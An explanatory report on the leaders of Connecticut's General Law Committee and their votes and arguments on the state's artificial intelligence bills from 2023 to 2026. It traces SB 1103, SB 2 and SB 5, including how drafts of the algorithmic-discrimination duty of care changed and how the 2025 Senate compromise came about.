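# The leaders of Connecticut's General Law Committee and the state's artificial intelligence bills, 2023 to 2026

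## The committee, its leaders and their votes

The General Law Committee is a joint committee of the Connecticut General Assembly, the state's legislature. It includes both senators and representatives, with one co-chair from each chamber. The senior minority-party member from each chamber serves as a ranking member. The committee works mostly on business and consumer questions. In 2023 it voted on a pharmacy bill. In March 2024 it approved an artificial intelligence bill and, on the same day, a consumer package on broadband service, junk fees and streaming (Connecticut Senate Democrats, 2024).

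AI has taken up a growing part of that work. SB 1103, on state government's use of AI, became law in 2023. SB 2 would have put duties on companies that build AI systems or use them to make decisions about people. It passed the Senate in 2024 and 2025, but the House never voted on it. SB 5 became law in 2026 as Public Act 26-15. The committee's co-chairs during these years were the Democrats James Maroney, Michael D'Agostino and Roland Lemar, and its ranking members were the Republicans Paul Cicarella and David Rutigliano.

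### How a bill moves through the committee

The 2025 version of SB 2 went through every stage short of a House vote. A bill can start as a proposal, a brief statement of what its sponsors want. The committee then votes to have a full text drafted. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Bill History* (2025) shows that General Law received SB 2 on January 8, voted to draft it on January 22 and had a text by February 19. The committee held a public hearing a week later and voted on the bill on March 21.

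Members can approve a different text from the one witnesses discussed at the hearing. In all its AI votes from 2023 to 2026, General Law chose a joint favorable substitute, which means it recommended the bill with a revised text. Each draft of a bill or amendment has an LCO number, named after the Legislative Commissioners' Office, which handles drafting. The 2025 substitute was LCO 6685. A reader has to compare the substitute with the earlier committee bill to see what the chairs changed after hearing testimony.

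After the committee vote, the drafting office reviews the text, and two staff offices analyze the bill and estimate its cost. SB 2 reached the Senate calendar on April 9, but the Senate can still send a bill on the calendar to other committees before voting on it. It sent SB 2 to Judiciary on May 1 and to Appropriations on May 8, and both approved it within days.

Much of the rewriting happens after General Law has finished with a bill. Senators filed seven amendments to the 2025 bill, and on May 14 they adopted two and passed the bill. In *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee*, the Connecticut Business and Industry Association (CBIA, 2024), which lobbies for employers, reported major changes to the 2024 bill between General Law's approval in March and the Senate's referral on April 17, although the general regulatory framework survived. A member who supports a bill in committee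 in March may therefore face a rather different one in April.

The House received the 2025 bill on May 16 and took no further action. The session ran into early June, so a lack of time doesn't explain this well. In 2026 the House put SB 5 on its calendar on April 22 and passed it nine days later, according to *CT SB00005* (2026), a page on the bill-tracking service LegiScan.

### The five leaders

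Maroney, a Democrat from Milford, represents the 14th Senate District. He was Senate chair by 2019 and still held the post in 2026, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's committee rosters for those years. No one else in this account ran the committee for as long. When the Senate passed SB 1103, Connecticut Senate Democrats' *State Senator James Maroney Leads Passage of Bill That Regulates Artificial Intelligence* (2023) credited him with writing and introducing it.

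His House counterpart changed between the 2023 and 2025 sessions. The State of Connecticut's *2022 legislative committee assignments* (2022) lists D'Agostino, a Democrat from the 91st House District, as House chair, and he led the House side when SB 1103 came up in 2023. Lemar, a Democrat from the 96th District, was House chair by the 2025 session. He co-sponsored SB 5 and the 2025 version of SB 2.

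Rutigliano, who represents the 123rd House District, was ranking member in 2022 and remained the senior House Republican on the committee through the later AI bills. Cicarella, of North Haven, represents the 34th Senate District. He was first elected in 2020 with 55% of the vote and won again in 2022 with 87% against a Green candidate, according to official figures in Connecticut Election History's *Paul Cicarella (R)*. Kevin Witkos, also a Republican, was the Senate ranking member in 2022. Neither Cicarella nor Rutigliano co-sponsored SB 2 in 2025 or SB 5 in 2026, so their votes and their part in negotiations are better evidence of their positions.

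John Kissel, a Republican senator from Enfield, was a rank-and-file member of General Law who also sat on Judiciary. He voted against AI bills in General Law more often than any of the committee's leaders did.

### SB 1103 and the working group

The governor signed SB 1103 into law as Public Act 23-16 on June 7, 2023. The law, *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2023), requires the Department of Administrative Services to publish a yearly inventory of the AI systems that state agencies use. Since February 2024, agencies have also had to assess whether an AI system would cause unlawful discrimination or disparate impact before introducing it. The courts have parallel duties. The act also created a working group to recommend, among other things, rules for private companies.

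Both parties supported the bill, which the Senate passed on May 11, 2023 on its consent calendar, a list of bills that no senator asks to vote against. Maroney told colleagues that the state needed to know where it was using AI and to test systems before relying on them. Cicarella said the bill would let residents understand the technology "in plain English and not in ones and zeros or in code," according to CT News Junkie's *Senate Passes Proposal to Review AI in State Government* (2023). The bill placed little burden on business because its new AI duties fell on public bodies.

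The final act was also narrower than some of its publicity suggested. Maroney's press release on the day of the Senate vote listed an Office of Artificial Intelligence and an AI officer among the bill's provisions, but the act includes neither. The Senate had adopted an amendment that day, and the release probably described an earlier draft.

The working group extended the discussion of AI from government to the private sector. Its tasks included assessing the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" as a basis for regulating companies. The General Law chairs had considerable control over the group. They led it with the executive director of the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering, and although they had no votes, each appointed one of the ten voting members. Their committee's staff administered the group, which had to report to the committee by February 1, 2024.

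The act reserved four of the ten votes for representatives of companies or trade associations that develop or use AI, and two for academics. The state's Commission on Women, Children, Seniors, Equity and Opportunity had a nonvoting seat.

SB 2 followed within weeks of the working group's deadline. The version that General Law approved contained "many, but not all, consensus items" from the group, according to CBIA's *Committee Approves Amended Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2024). CBIA, a business lobby, had reason to stress the omissions, but its remark shows that the chairs could not present SB 2 simply as the group's agreed plan.

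### From a unanimous vote to a split one

The General Law Committee approved the first SB 2 on March 12, 2024, by 22 votes to none. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) shows that all eight Republicans, including Cicarella and Rutigliano, and 14 of the 15 Democrats voted yes. The other Democrat was absent.

The committee did not always vote unanimously. A year earlier, seven of its eight Republicans voted against the pharmacy bill, which cleared the committee 16–7 (LegiScan, *Roll Call*, 2023).

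The agreement on SB 2 lasted six weeks. On April 24 the Senate passed the bill 24–12, with Democrats in favor and Republicans against, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Advancement of Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2024). All 36 senators voted, so Cicarella must have opposed the bill he had supported in committee. Kissel must have opposed it too, two days after he voted yes in the Judiciary Committee, which approved the bill 29–6 on April 22, according to the list published by FastDemocracy (2024). A yes vote in committee can mean little more than a willingness to keep a bill moving while others work on it.

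The 2025 committee vote was less comfortable for the chairs but shows more about individual members. On March 21, with Maroney presiding, Rutigliano moved approval of SB 2 and the House vice chair, Gary Turco, seconded. The motion carried 17–4. Rutigliano, whose motion alone could have been a courtesy, also voted for the bill. The Connecticut General Assembly's *General Law Committee Vote Tally Sheet* (2025) records yes votes from Maroney and Lemar and no votes from Cicarella, Kissel, and Representatives Jensen and Yaccarino. John Fonfara, the Senate vice chair, was absent and did not vote.

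The two ranking Republicans disagreed on the bill. Both Republican senators on the committee opposed it, while three of the five Republican representatives supported it. The Senate passed an amended version 32–4 in May, after negotiations between the parties. Republicans held 11 Senate seats, so at least seven Republican senators must have voted for it.

The committee had two AI bills before it on March 16, 2026. One was SB 86, Democratic Governor Ned Lamont's bill. Lemar presided, Maroney moved approval, and all four leaders voted yes. The Connecticut General Assembly's *General Law Committee Vote Tally Sheet* (2026) records a 20–1 vote, with Kissel opposed and Representative Melissa Osborne absent.

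The other was SB 5, "An Act Concerning Online Safety", which combined AI rules with other measures. It passed 21–0, again with one member absent. If that was Osborne again, as seems likely, all four leaders and Kissel also voted for SB 5. Some members later voted against the bill in Judiciary (33–7) and Appropriations (41–12), but they never came close to stopping it.

The table gives the General Law and floor votes in order.

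| Date | Bill | Body | Result | Committee leaders and other details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 9, 2023 | SB 1103 | General Law | Approved | Maroney, D'Agostino, Cicarella and Rutigliano were members; individual votes not established |
| May 11, 2023 | SB 1103 | Senate | Passed | Consent calendar, no opposition |
| May–June 2023 | SB 1103 | House | Passed | Signed June 7 |
| March 12, 2024 | SB 2 | General Law | 22–0 | Cicarella and Rutigliano yes; one Democrat, not identified, absent |
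| April 24, 2024 | SB 2 | Senate | 24–12 | Republicans opposed |
| 2024 session | SB 2 | House | No vote | On the calendar from April 25 |
| March 21, 2025 | SB 2 | General Law | 17–4 | Maroney, Lemar and Rutigliano yes; Cicarella no |
| May 14, 2025 | SB 2 | Senate | 32–4 | Passed with two amendments |
| 2025 session | SB 2 | House | No vote | On the calendar from May 16 |
| March 16, 2026 | SB 86 | General Law | 20–1 | Maroney, Lemar, Cicarella and Rutigliano yes |
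| March 16, 2026 | SB 5 | General Law | 21–0 | No leader opposed; one member absent |
| April 21, 2026 | SB 5 | Senate | 32–4 | Passed with one amendment |
| May 1, 2026 | SB 5 | House | 131–17 | Signed May 27 |

The chairs won every committee vote by a wide margin, but SB 2 failed twice in the House without a vote, so members of both parties could avoid taking a recorded position.

### The leadership after the November 2026 election

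In early December 2026, the committee's leaders are still those of the 2025–2026 term. Maroney and Lemar are the chairs, and Cicarella and Rutigliano are the ranking members. Assignments for the next session, which opens on January 6, 2027, are still undecided.

The election has affected the committee's Republicans most. Connecticut Daily Intel's *Democrats on track for historic Connecticut Senate majority* (2026) reported that Kissel, a 16-term incumbent, lost to the Democrat David Kiner by 56% to 44%. Cicarella's race against the Democrat Brandi Mandato went to a recount. He had beaten her by 13 percentage points two years earlier, according to Connecticut Election History's *Brandi Mandato (D)*. If the recount goes against him, General Law will lose both of its Republican senators.

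Democrats will hold at least 32 of the 36 Senate seats, including all 25 they held before, Maroney's among them, according to *Senate Democrats Win Largest CT Senate Majority Ever* (CT Capitol Dispatch, 2026). That leaves three or four Republican senators to cover every joint committee. Martin Looney, the Democratic president pro tempore and a co-sponsor of SB 2 and SB 5, is retiring, and Stephen Harding, the Senate Republican leader, lost his seat. On election night, Democrats were on course for at least 111 of the 151 House seats, according to *Blue wave crashes over CT General Assembly* (Pazniokas, 2026).

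## The chairs' case for a legal duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination

Maroney's public argument for SB 2 was mostly about timing. When the Senate passed the first version in April 2024, Connecticut Senate Democrats quoted him as saying "we can't wait to act". He argued that social media had grown under light regulation over the previous 15 years, and that this had harmed society in some ways and benefited it in others. He wanted rules for AI before the same thing happened again. He didn't need to prove that AI had already done widespread damage to make this argument, but he did have to assume that late regulation works worse than early regulation.

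Maroney didn't mention the option of waiting for Congress in his remarks that day, but even opponents of the bill assumed federal inaction. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025), the committee staff's summary of testimony, records that Daniel O'Keefe, the state's economic development commissioner, opposed the regulatory part of SB 2 and suggested a regional approach in the absence of federal action. By then Colorado had enacted a law on high-risk AI systems, so Connecticut would no longer have been the first state with such a law.

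Lemar made a similar but more general case in Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senate Democrat Priority Bills on AI and Price Gouging Pass in Committee* (2025). He praised Maroney's work, called SB 2 "a strong statement on behalf of Connecticut residents", and said the bill would welcome AI's benefits while protecting people from misuse. He didn't mention discrimination or liability. Maroney and six other Democratic senators signed a letter that presented the bill as a way to protect individuals, promote AI in business and help workers.

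D'Agostino's views on AI liability are harder to establish. Connecticut Senate Democrats' *General Law Committee Sends Artificial Intelligence, Consumer Protection Bills to Senate Floor* (2024) and the caucus's release on the April floor vote quote only Maroney, as one might expect from a Senate caucus. On the day of the committee vote, Maroney gave deepfakes as his example of harm and did not mention biased hiring or lending.

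Other supporters argued more directly that AI systems absorb existing bias. Tanya Hughes, executive director of the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, the state's civil rights agency, wrote in her 2025 testimony that AI "has the capacity to reinforce and perpetuate existing discrimination" because its training data come from a world that discrimination has shaped. She gave examples from hiring, translation and the deployment of resources, and called for careful and consistent oversight. Representative Hubert Delany, a co-sponsor, cited discrimination in hiring, housing and lending.

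To show the scale of the problem, the Senate Democrats' 2025 release also said that 80–88% of companies use AI in employment decisions and that 50–70% of large landlords use it to screen tenants. The release gave no source for either range. Rates of use are also weak evidence of how often these systems treat people unfairly.

Existing law already banned much of this discrimination, so the case for a new duty depends on the difficulty of detecting it. An applicant may never learn that software rejected her, and the employer may not know that the product it bought disadvantages some groups. A duty to test systems and disclose their use would help with both problems. Connecticut Senate Democrats came close to making this argument when they wrote that the bill would "reveal discrimination" in housing, lending, employment and government services.

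### The duty in the 2025 bill

The committee's most detailed version of the duty is in LCO 6685, its March 2025 substitute, which the Connecticut General Assembly printed as File 603 of *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025). From October 1, 2026, developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems would have had to use reasonable care to protect Connecticut residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The same duty would have applied to "integrators", companies that build someone else's high-risk system into a product they offer to others. Under a reasonable care standard, a company is liable for a biased result only if it failed to take sensible precautions.

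Algorithmic discrimination meant any use of an AI system that results in unlawful differential treatment of, or impact on, people in a group that state or federal law protects. Because the definition included the word "unlawful", existing civil rights law determined which differences counted. The obligation to look for them in advance was new.

A system was high-risk if it was intended to make a consequential decision or be a substantial factor in one. Consequential decisions included those about access to jobs, education, health care and essential government services, and about the terms of loans, housing, insurance and legal services. A substantial factor was an AI output that altered the outcome, such as a score that a landlord used to reject an applicant. Spam filters, spreadsheets and video games were not high-risk unless someone used them in such a decision.

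The definition of a substantial factor also excluded an output if a person took part in the data processing behind it, considered the data meaningfully and had authority to change the result. A manager who only read a finished score would probably not have met that test, but companies would have had an incentive to argue that their managers did.

Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants. The developer would have to give the employer documents on:

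- the system's intended uses and its known harmful uses;
- the types of data used in training, and the system's known limitations;
- how the developer tested for discrimination and what it did to reduce the risk;
- how a person should monitor the system in use.

The developer would also have to supply, as far as feasible, the information the employer needs for its own impact assessment, and publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it manages their risks.

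The employer, as deployer, would then need a risk management program that set out the staff and procedures for finding and reducing discrimination. The program would have to be reasonable for the employer's size and the sensitivity of the data. The bill cited recognized standards such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The employer would also complete an impact assessment when it deployed the system, every year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment would cover the system's purpose, inputs and outputs, the foreseeable risks of discrimination, the steps taken against them, and the monitoring after deployment. A separate yearly review would check whether the system was discriminating. If the employer discovered that the system had discriminated against at least 1,000 consumers, it would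 have 90 days to tell the attorney general.

Employers could pass much of this work to the developer by contract, but only if they used the system as intended, they made the developer's impact assessment available to consumers, and the system kept learning from data beyond their own. They still owed reasonable care and had to deal with applicants directly.

Before using the system to make a decision about applicants, the employer would notify them and describe the system and its purpose in plain language. Rejected applicants would receive the main reasons for the decision, including how much the AI contributed, what type of data it processed and where the data came from. They could also examine their personal data and correct any errors.

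Under the bill, an applicant could appeal a decision only if it rested on inaccurate personal data, and the appeal would include human review if technically feasible. An applicant whom the system marked down because of a biased pattern could not appeal if her data were accurate, which is a significant limit for a bill about discrimination. She would have to rely on the attorney general or on existing civil rights law.

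### Enforcement and protection for companies

Only the attorney general could enforce these duties. The legislature's fiscal analysts estimated that the office would need seven more employees, including three assistant attorneys general and two information technology analysts. Their salaries would cost $485,000 in the first fiscal year and $640,000 in the second.

Individuals could not sue under the bill. A violation counted as an unfair trade practice under CUTPA, the state's general consumer protection statute, but CUTPA's provision for private suits did not apply. The bill did not affect claims under other laws. A rejected applicant could still bring an ordinary discrimination case, and the employer could not use the bill's presumption or special defense there.

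The main protection for companies was that, in a suit by the attorney general, a court would presume a company had used reasonable care if it had met the bill's specific requirements. The attorney general could rebut this presumption with evidence, so compliance didn't guarantee immunity, but the requirements gave companies a fairly clear list of things to do.

For the first year, the attorney general also had to give a company notice of any violation that seemed curable and 60 days to fix it. After September 2027, the attorney general could decide whether to offer that chance, based on factors such as the number of violations and the likelihood of injury to the public. A company also had a defense if it found a violation through red-teaming (adversarial testing of its own system), fixed it within 60 days, showed that it had mitigated any harm, and otherwise complied with a recognized risk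 framework.

Insurers met the bill's requirements if they maintained a written AI program under the Insurance Commissioner's rules. Banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders met them if regulators examined them under published AI rules at least as strict as the bill's, with regular audits for discrimination. Much of the practical protection in lending and insurance would therefore have come from those industries' existing regulators.

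The bill also exempted systems approved by a federal agency such as the Food and Drug Administration, and most contract work for the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and NASA. The contract exemption did not cover high-risk systems used in employment or housing decisions. Companies could keep trade secrets confidential, but a deployer that withheld information from a consumer had to say so and explain why. A company that relied on an exemption had to prove that it qualified.

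### How the committee changed the 2024 bill

Three postings of the 2024 bill share one title. LCO 1489, the committee bill in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dates from February. The March 12 substitute, also posted as the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), ends with a line recording only General Law's approval. Open States' *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a bill-tracking page, shows that the bill received file number 188 on April 2, before any other committee had acted on it, so File 188 is the March substitute.

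The remaining copy of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has the same definitions and duties as the March substitute, though an added line recording the Judiciary Committee's approval in April makes it look like a later draft. The committee issued no new file, and the copy appears to leave out the amendment that the Senate adopted on April 17.

The table compares the committee's starting draft and its substitute in each year.

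| Provision | LCO 1489, February 2024 | Substitute, March 2024 | LCO 5014, February 2025 | LCO 6685, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination | An automated decision tool materially increases the risk of unjustified treatment or impact | Same test, for any AI system | Use of an AI system results in unlawful treatment or impact | Same |
| Carve-outs from that definition | None | Self-testing, efforts to increase diversity, private clubs | Same | Same, but "testing" replaces "self-testing" |
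| High-risk system | Makes or controls a consequential decision when deployed | Developed and marketed, or modified, to make or control one | Makes or is a substantial factor in one when deployed | Intended to make or be a substantial factor in one |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, Consumer Protection, civil rights commission | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Rights after an adverse decision | None | None | Explanation, correction, limited appeal | Same, with a "high-level" explanation |

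In 2024 the committee narrowed the definition of algorithmic discrimination by adding exceptions. One covered self-testing. A company that tests whether its hiring model disadvantages women may produce discriminatory results, and without an exception the test itself could look like a violation. The exception applied only if the company's sole purpose was to find or prevent discrimination, or otherwise to comply with the law. A separate exception covered efforts to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

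The new test for high-risk systems probably mattered more. Under LCO 1489, whether a system was high-risk depended on how a company used it. Under the substitute, a system was high-risk only if someone had developed and marketed it for consequential decisions, or modified it for them. The first test would have covered an employer that asked an ordinary chatbot to choose between applicants, but the second might well not have.

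The committee also dropped the broadest liability provision in any of these drafts. LCO 1489 would have required developers of generative AI, systems that produce text, images and other content, to use reasonable care against a long list of harms, including deceptive trade practices, unlawful disparate impact, invasion of privacy, infringement of intellectual property, and emotional, financial or physical injury that state law could redress. The substitute replaced this provision with documentation duties for general-purpose models and rules on labeling synthetic content. But it extended the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination to developers of general-purpose models, where LCO 1489 had applied it only to developers of high-risk systems.

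The committee moved toward tougher enforcement. CBIA told its members that the substitute let the Department of Consumer Protection and the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities enforce the bill, as well as the attorney general. A deployer that failed to use reasonable care would commit a discriminatory practice and face a fine of $3,000 to $7,000 for each violation. The commission could not bring a case if the attorney general or the department had already sued over the same conduct.

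The substitute still ruled out private suits, but less broadly. Under LCO 1489, the bill's duties created no private right of action for violations of the bill "or any other law", and the committee deleted those four words. The remaining clause covered sections 1 to 8, but not section 11, which contained the commission's new powers. People can complain to the commission about discriminatory practices, so an individual would have had at least an indirect way to start a case.

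In return, the substitute gave companies some further protection by exempting research and testing done before a system reached the market, and AI systems approved by the Food and Drug Administration. It left the 60-day cure period unchanged.

### How the committee changed the 2025 bill

The bill had already changed considerably when it returned in February 2025. LCO 5014, the committee bill in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave consumers the rights to explanation, correction and appeal that the 2024 substitute lacked. It also covered AI that was a "substantial" factor in a decision, where the earlier drafts had required a "controlling" one. But it removed the civil rights commission and the Department of Consumer Protection as enforcers, and it required companies to report discrimination to the state only when it affected at least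 1,000 people, whereas the 2024 substitute had set no minimum.

The committee amended this draft before its March vote. According to the staff's Joint Favorable Report, the substitute "intends to clarify various terms and definitions" in response to testimony. Some edits did that, such as adding "adversarial" to the definition of red-teaming, but many others reduced what companies had to do.

LCO 5014 covered student assessments, systems that detect cheating or plagiarism, and software that assigns tasks to employees in ways that affect their conditions of work. The committee's substitute dropped all three and limited the employment and education provisions to decisions about "access", including hiring, pay, promotion, firing, admissions and financial aid. Under the substitute, a student wrongly flagged by a plagiarism detector would have lost the explanation and the chance of appeal that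 LCO 5014 offered.

For the second year running, the committee also changed the high-risk test from what a system does to what someone intends it to do. But while LCO 5014 had exempted systems for narrow procedural tasks outright, the substitute withdrew that exemption if a system was in practice a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

The substitute removed a potentially important choice for consumers. LCO 5014 would have required deployers to tell people about a right to opt out of any automated decision-making based on their personal data. The substitute required deployers to tell people only about the opt-out right in existing state privacy law, where that right applied.

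Developers gained the most from the substitute. LCO 5014 required makers of general-purpose models to keep detailed technical documentation, describe their training data and adopt a copyright policy. The substitute required them to provide only what deployers and other developers needed to comply with the bill, and only if a high-risk system could use the model. It also made each developer responsible only for its own contribution when several had worked on a system.

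Both drafts required a developer that learned its system had discriminated against at least 1,000 people to disclose the risks to the attorney general and to deployers, but the substitute limited this duty to "previously disclosed" risks. Read literally, the substitute would have required developers to report only risks they had already disclosed, not new ones. The wording may have been a drafting mistake, but the committee approved it.

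The substitute also extended special treatment to mortgage lenders, banks' service providers and some telehealth companies. The change from "self-testing" to "testing" was minor by comparison. It probably let a company rely more easily on tests that an outside firm ran for it.

The committee did not make the one change the civil rights commission requested. Hughes strongly supported the bill, although her agency no longer had a role in enforcing it. Her request concerned the exemption for private clubs and other establishments not open to the public, which relied on the federal Civil Rights Act of 1964. She wanted the definition of algorithmic discrimination to follow Connecticut's law on places of public accommodation, but the substitute kept the federal wording. Staff noted elsewhere in the same report that the state's protections often go further than federal ones, so the choice could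 have determined whether the bill covered some clubs.

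## The ranking Republicans' case for narrower liability, and the 2025 compromise

Cicarella voted against LCO 6685, the committee's text of SB 2, in March 2025. In May he co-sponsored an amendment that kept the bill's main disclosure rules but removed its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. On the night the Senate adopted the amendment, he argued that the new text kept significant consumer protections while limiting developers' and users' exposure to lawsuits, as CT Mirror (2025) paraphrased him. He wanted companies to know they were welcome in Connecticut, and said the state should "not put burdens on them" through regulations or fees.

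No comparable statement by Rutigliano on SB 2 is on record. His caucus, the Connecticut House Republicans, publicized his support for the 2026 law, a different bill, in *Rep. Rutigliano Joins Governor Lamont for Signing of Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. He also voted differently from Cicarella on SB 2, so Cicarella's argument can't be taken as his.

### The argument about costs and lawsuits

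Cicarella's reported remarks were brief, and the employers' lobby CBIA gave much of the detail behind this position. In *Lawmakers Advance AI Regulatory Bills* (2025), CBIA objected that LCO 6685 would require impact assessments, risk management programs and yearly documentation from businesses of all sizes. Chris Davis of CBIA predicted that many small businesses would lack the time and money to comply and might give up useful AI tools instead.

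This is the most persuasive part of the case, because much of the cost would be the same for every company. A firm that hires five people a year would have had to assess its hiring software as often as one that hires 5,000, unless it could pass the work to the developer by contract. Companies' positions on the 2024 bill fit this account. Microsoft and IBM favored it, according to Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections*, and Maroney said Google had gone from opposing it to being neutral. The Consumer Technology Association, whose members are mostly small or mid-sized companies, opposed it.

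The point about litigation is weaker against LCO 6685, which barred individuals from suing under it. The attorney general could still have sued companies for failing to take reasonable care. A company's written risk assessment might also have helped a rejected applicant who sued under an existing discrimination law. In the remarks CT Mirror reported, Cicarella didn't say which of these risks worried him.

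He also spoke of attracting business to the state. But the bill covered anyone doing business in Connecticut, so a company that moved its head office to Massachusetts would still have been covered unless it stopped serving Connecticut customers. Some software vendors might have left such a small market, though neither Cicarella nor CBIA named one that planned to.

### The Republican votes

Cicarella and Rutigliano both voted for SB 2 in committee in March 2024, and neither gave a reason on the record. Six weeks later, Cicarella and every other Republican senator voted against it, even though Maroney had narrowed the bill in the meantime, as Connecticut Public reported. The politics had changed more than the bill had, and two days before the Senate vote, Governor Lamont's office said he remained concerned about stifling innovation.

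Stephen Harding, the Republican leader, said on the floor that he feared unintended consequences. Tony Hwang of Fairfield, another Republican, who had served on the state's AI task force, said there that he dearly wanted to support the bill but did not know how it would affect people. According to ArcaMax's *Connecticut Senate approves bill to regulate artificial intelligence and criminalize 'deepfake' pornography* (2024), he also called it "dangerous" to give the attorney general, an elected official, too much power over AI. That objection concerned a central feature of SB 2, which relied on the attorney general so that private plaintiffs would have no role.

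Kissel more bluntly called SB 2 "a bad bill for business in Connecticut" and urged Lamont to veto it, ArcaMax reported. He pictured state officials asking every company with 50 or more employees what software it used and whether the software had inadvertently harmed anyone. Cicarella's reasons for voting no in 2024 are not on record, though he may have agreed with some of Kissel's objections.

The two ranking members split in March 2025, when Rutigliano voted yes and Cicarella voted no. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Vote Tally Sheet* (2025) lists no reasons for either vote.

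In another committee vote that session, Cicarella, Rutigliano and Kissel all supported SB 1249, Lamont's lighter AI bill, according to FastDemocracy's *An Act Addressing Innovations in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). CBIA liked that bill's disclosure rules and its clarification that using AI does not excuse discrimination under existing law. Cicarella's vote shows that he was willing to regulate AI to some extent, and he probably objected to SB 2 because of its new duties and the liability attached to them.

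Rutigliano's votes for both bills suggest that he was more open to state regulation than Vin Candelora, his party's leader in the House, who argued that one state could not regulate AI and that Congress should do so. Because Rutigliano voted for both, it is unclear which approach he preferred.

Kissel opposed SB 2 in the Judiciary Committee, which approved it 28–11 on May 6. He cited the state economic development commissioner's warning that businesses might avoid Connecticut and said he would stay opposed until Lamont and legislators reached "a meeting of the minds" (Keating, 2025, *Proposed CT artificial intelligence law moves forward*). Eight days later he co-sponsored the Senate compromise, although Lamont had given no sign of agreeing to it.

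### How the senators reached a deal

Maroney gave up the mandatory duty of care before he had a deal with Republicans. He filed two amendments under his name alone, LCO 8188 and LCO 8464, and both replaced the duty with an incentive.

The incentive was protection from punitive damages, the extra sum a court can award to punish a defendant. If a rejected applicant sued an employer under CUTPA for algorithmic discrimination, the court could not have awarded punitive damages as long as the employer had taken certain precautions and avoided willful, wanton or grossly negligent conduct. Under LCO 8464, an employer could qualify by fully complying with a recognized standard such as NIST's risk framework, or by carrying out the impact assessments, annual reviews and other work that LCO 6685 had required. An employer that did neither would not have broken any new rule, but it would have risked a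 larger award if it lost.

This plan relied on private lawsuits, which LCO 6685 had excluded from its own enforcement system. Maroney's drafts created no new right to sue, but a cautious company could have read them as an acknowledgment that CUTPA already allowed such claims. That might help explain why Republicans still wanted the sections removed. It would also fit Cicarella's remark about litigation, though he isn't on record as making this point.

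Eight of the 11 Republican senators, including Kissel but not Cicarella, still wanted changes and filed amendment LCO 8448. It would have rewritten the definition of an "intentional and substantial modification", the kind of change to an AI system that required a new impact assessment. The Senate never took it up.

On May 14 Maroney announced that he had rewritten the two discrimination sections as incentives. Within hours he removed both sections to try to win Republican votes, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*. Leading Senate Democrats spent the day in talks with Republicans, as Craven reported in *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them* (2025). Cicarella and a Republican lawyer, Melanie Dykas, went over late revisions with Maroney.

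The result was LCO 8540, a strike-all amendment. Republican senators Cicarella, Kissel, Heather Somers and Jason Perillo joined Maroney as sponsors. Lemar and three other Democrats also signed it. No House Republican signed it, including Rutigliano.

Government Technology reported that debate began at about 10:30 p.m. and that Cicarella and Somers led the Republican support. The Senate passed the bill shortly before midnight, with all 25 Democrats and seven Republicans voting yes. Only Hwang, Eric Berthel, Ryan Fazio and Rob Sampson voted no, so Harding must have voted for the bill a year after warning about its predecessor.

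### What survived from LCO 6685

LCO 8540 kept most of what companies had to tell consumers and dropped nearly everything they had to do to find and prevent discrimination.

| Provision | LCO 6685, March 2025 | LCO 8540, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers, integrators and deployers | None |
| Risk programs, impact assessments and yearly reviews | Deployers | None |
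| Documentation of high-risk systems | Developers, or integrators by contract | None |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Unless obvious | Same |
| Notice before a consequential decision | Yes | Yes, with less detail |
| Reasons for an adverse decision | Yes | Same |
| Personal data behind an adverse decision | Right to examine and correct | Right to correct |
| Appeal | Only if the data were wrong | Same |
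| Decisions about health care and insurance | Yes, with exemptions | None |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only, under CUTPA | Same |
| Private suits under the bill | None | Same |
| Chance to fix violations | 60 days, guaranteed in the first year | None |
| Special defenses | Yes | None |

The amendment made appeals harder to win because it dropped the consumer's right to examine the data. Consumers would have learned what type of data the system used and where it came from, but they could have seen the data itself only if another law allowed it. The deal also dropped a right that Maroney had offered shortly before in LCO 8464, which would have let people appeal any adverse decision, whether or not the data was wrong.

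Some changes went against companies. LCO 6685 had covered only systems intended to make or substantially influence consequential decisions. LCO 8540 covered any system that did so in practice, and it counted an AI output as a substantial factor if it could change the result. It also dropped the earlier exception for outputs that a person had meaningfully considered and could change. Maroney had made these changes in his own drafts, and the Republican sponsors accepted them. The wider definition mattered less to companies once it triggered only notices, explanations and limited appeals.

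The amendment also removed much of the protection companies had under LCO 6685, including the 60-day period to fix a violation and the defense for companies that found and corrected their own violations. The attorney general could have sued over a missing notice without first giving the company a chance to correct it. Careless companies would have faced more legal risk, although they would have had far fewer duties.

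LCO 8540 gave health care two exemptions. It took health care services off the list of consequential decisions, and it exempted health plans, health care providers and their business associates under federal health privacy law from the disclosure rules. The second exemption covered the whole organization, so a hospital that used AI to reject a job applicant would not have owed her the notice, explanation or appeal that another employer using the same software would have owed.

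The exemption for federal contractors was similarly broad. LCO 8540 exempted contractors for any federal agency and, unlike LCO 6685, made no exception for employment or housing decisions. CBIA's *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025) told employers that only the health privacy exemption had survived, but the contractor exemption had survived too. Banks did lose the special treatment LCO 6685 had given them, so a bank without a federal contract would have had to explain an AI-assisted loan refusal.

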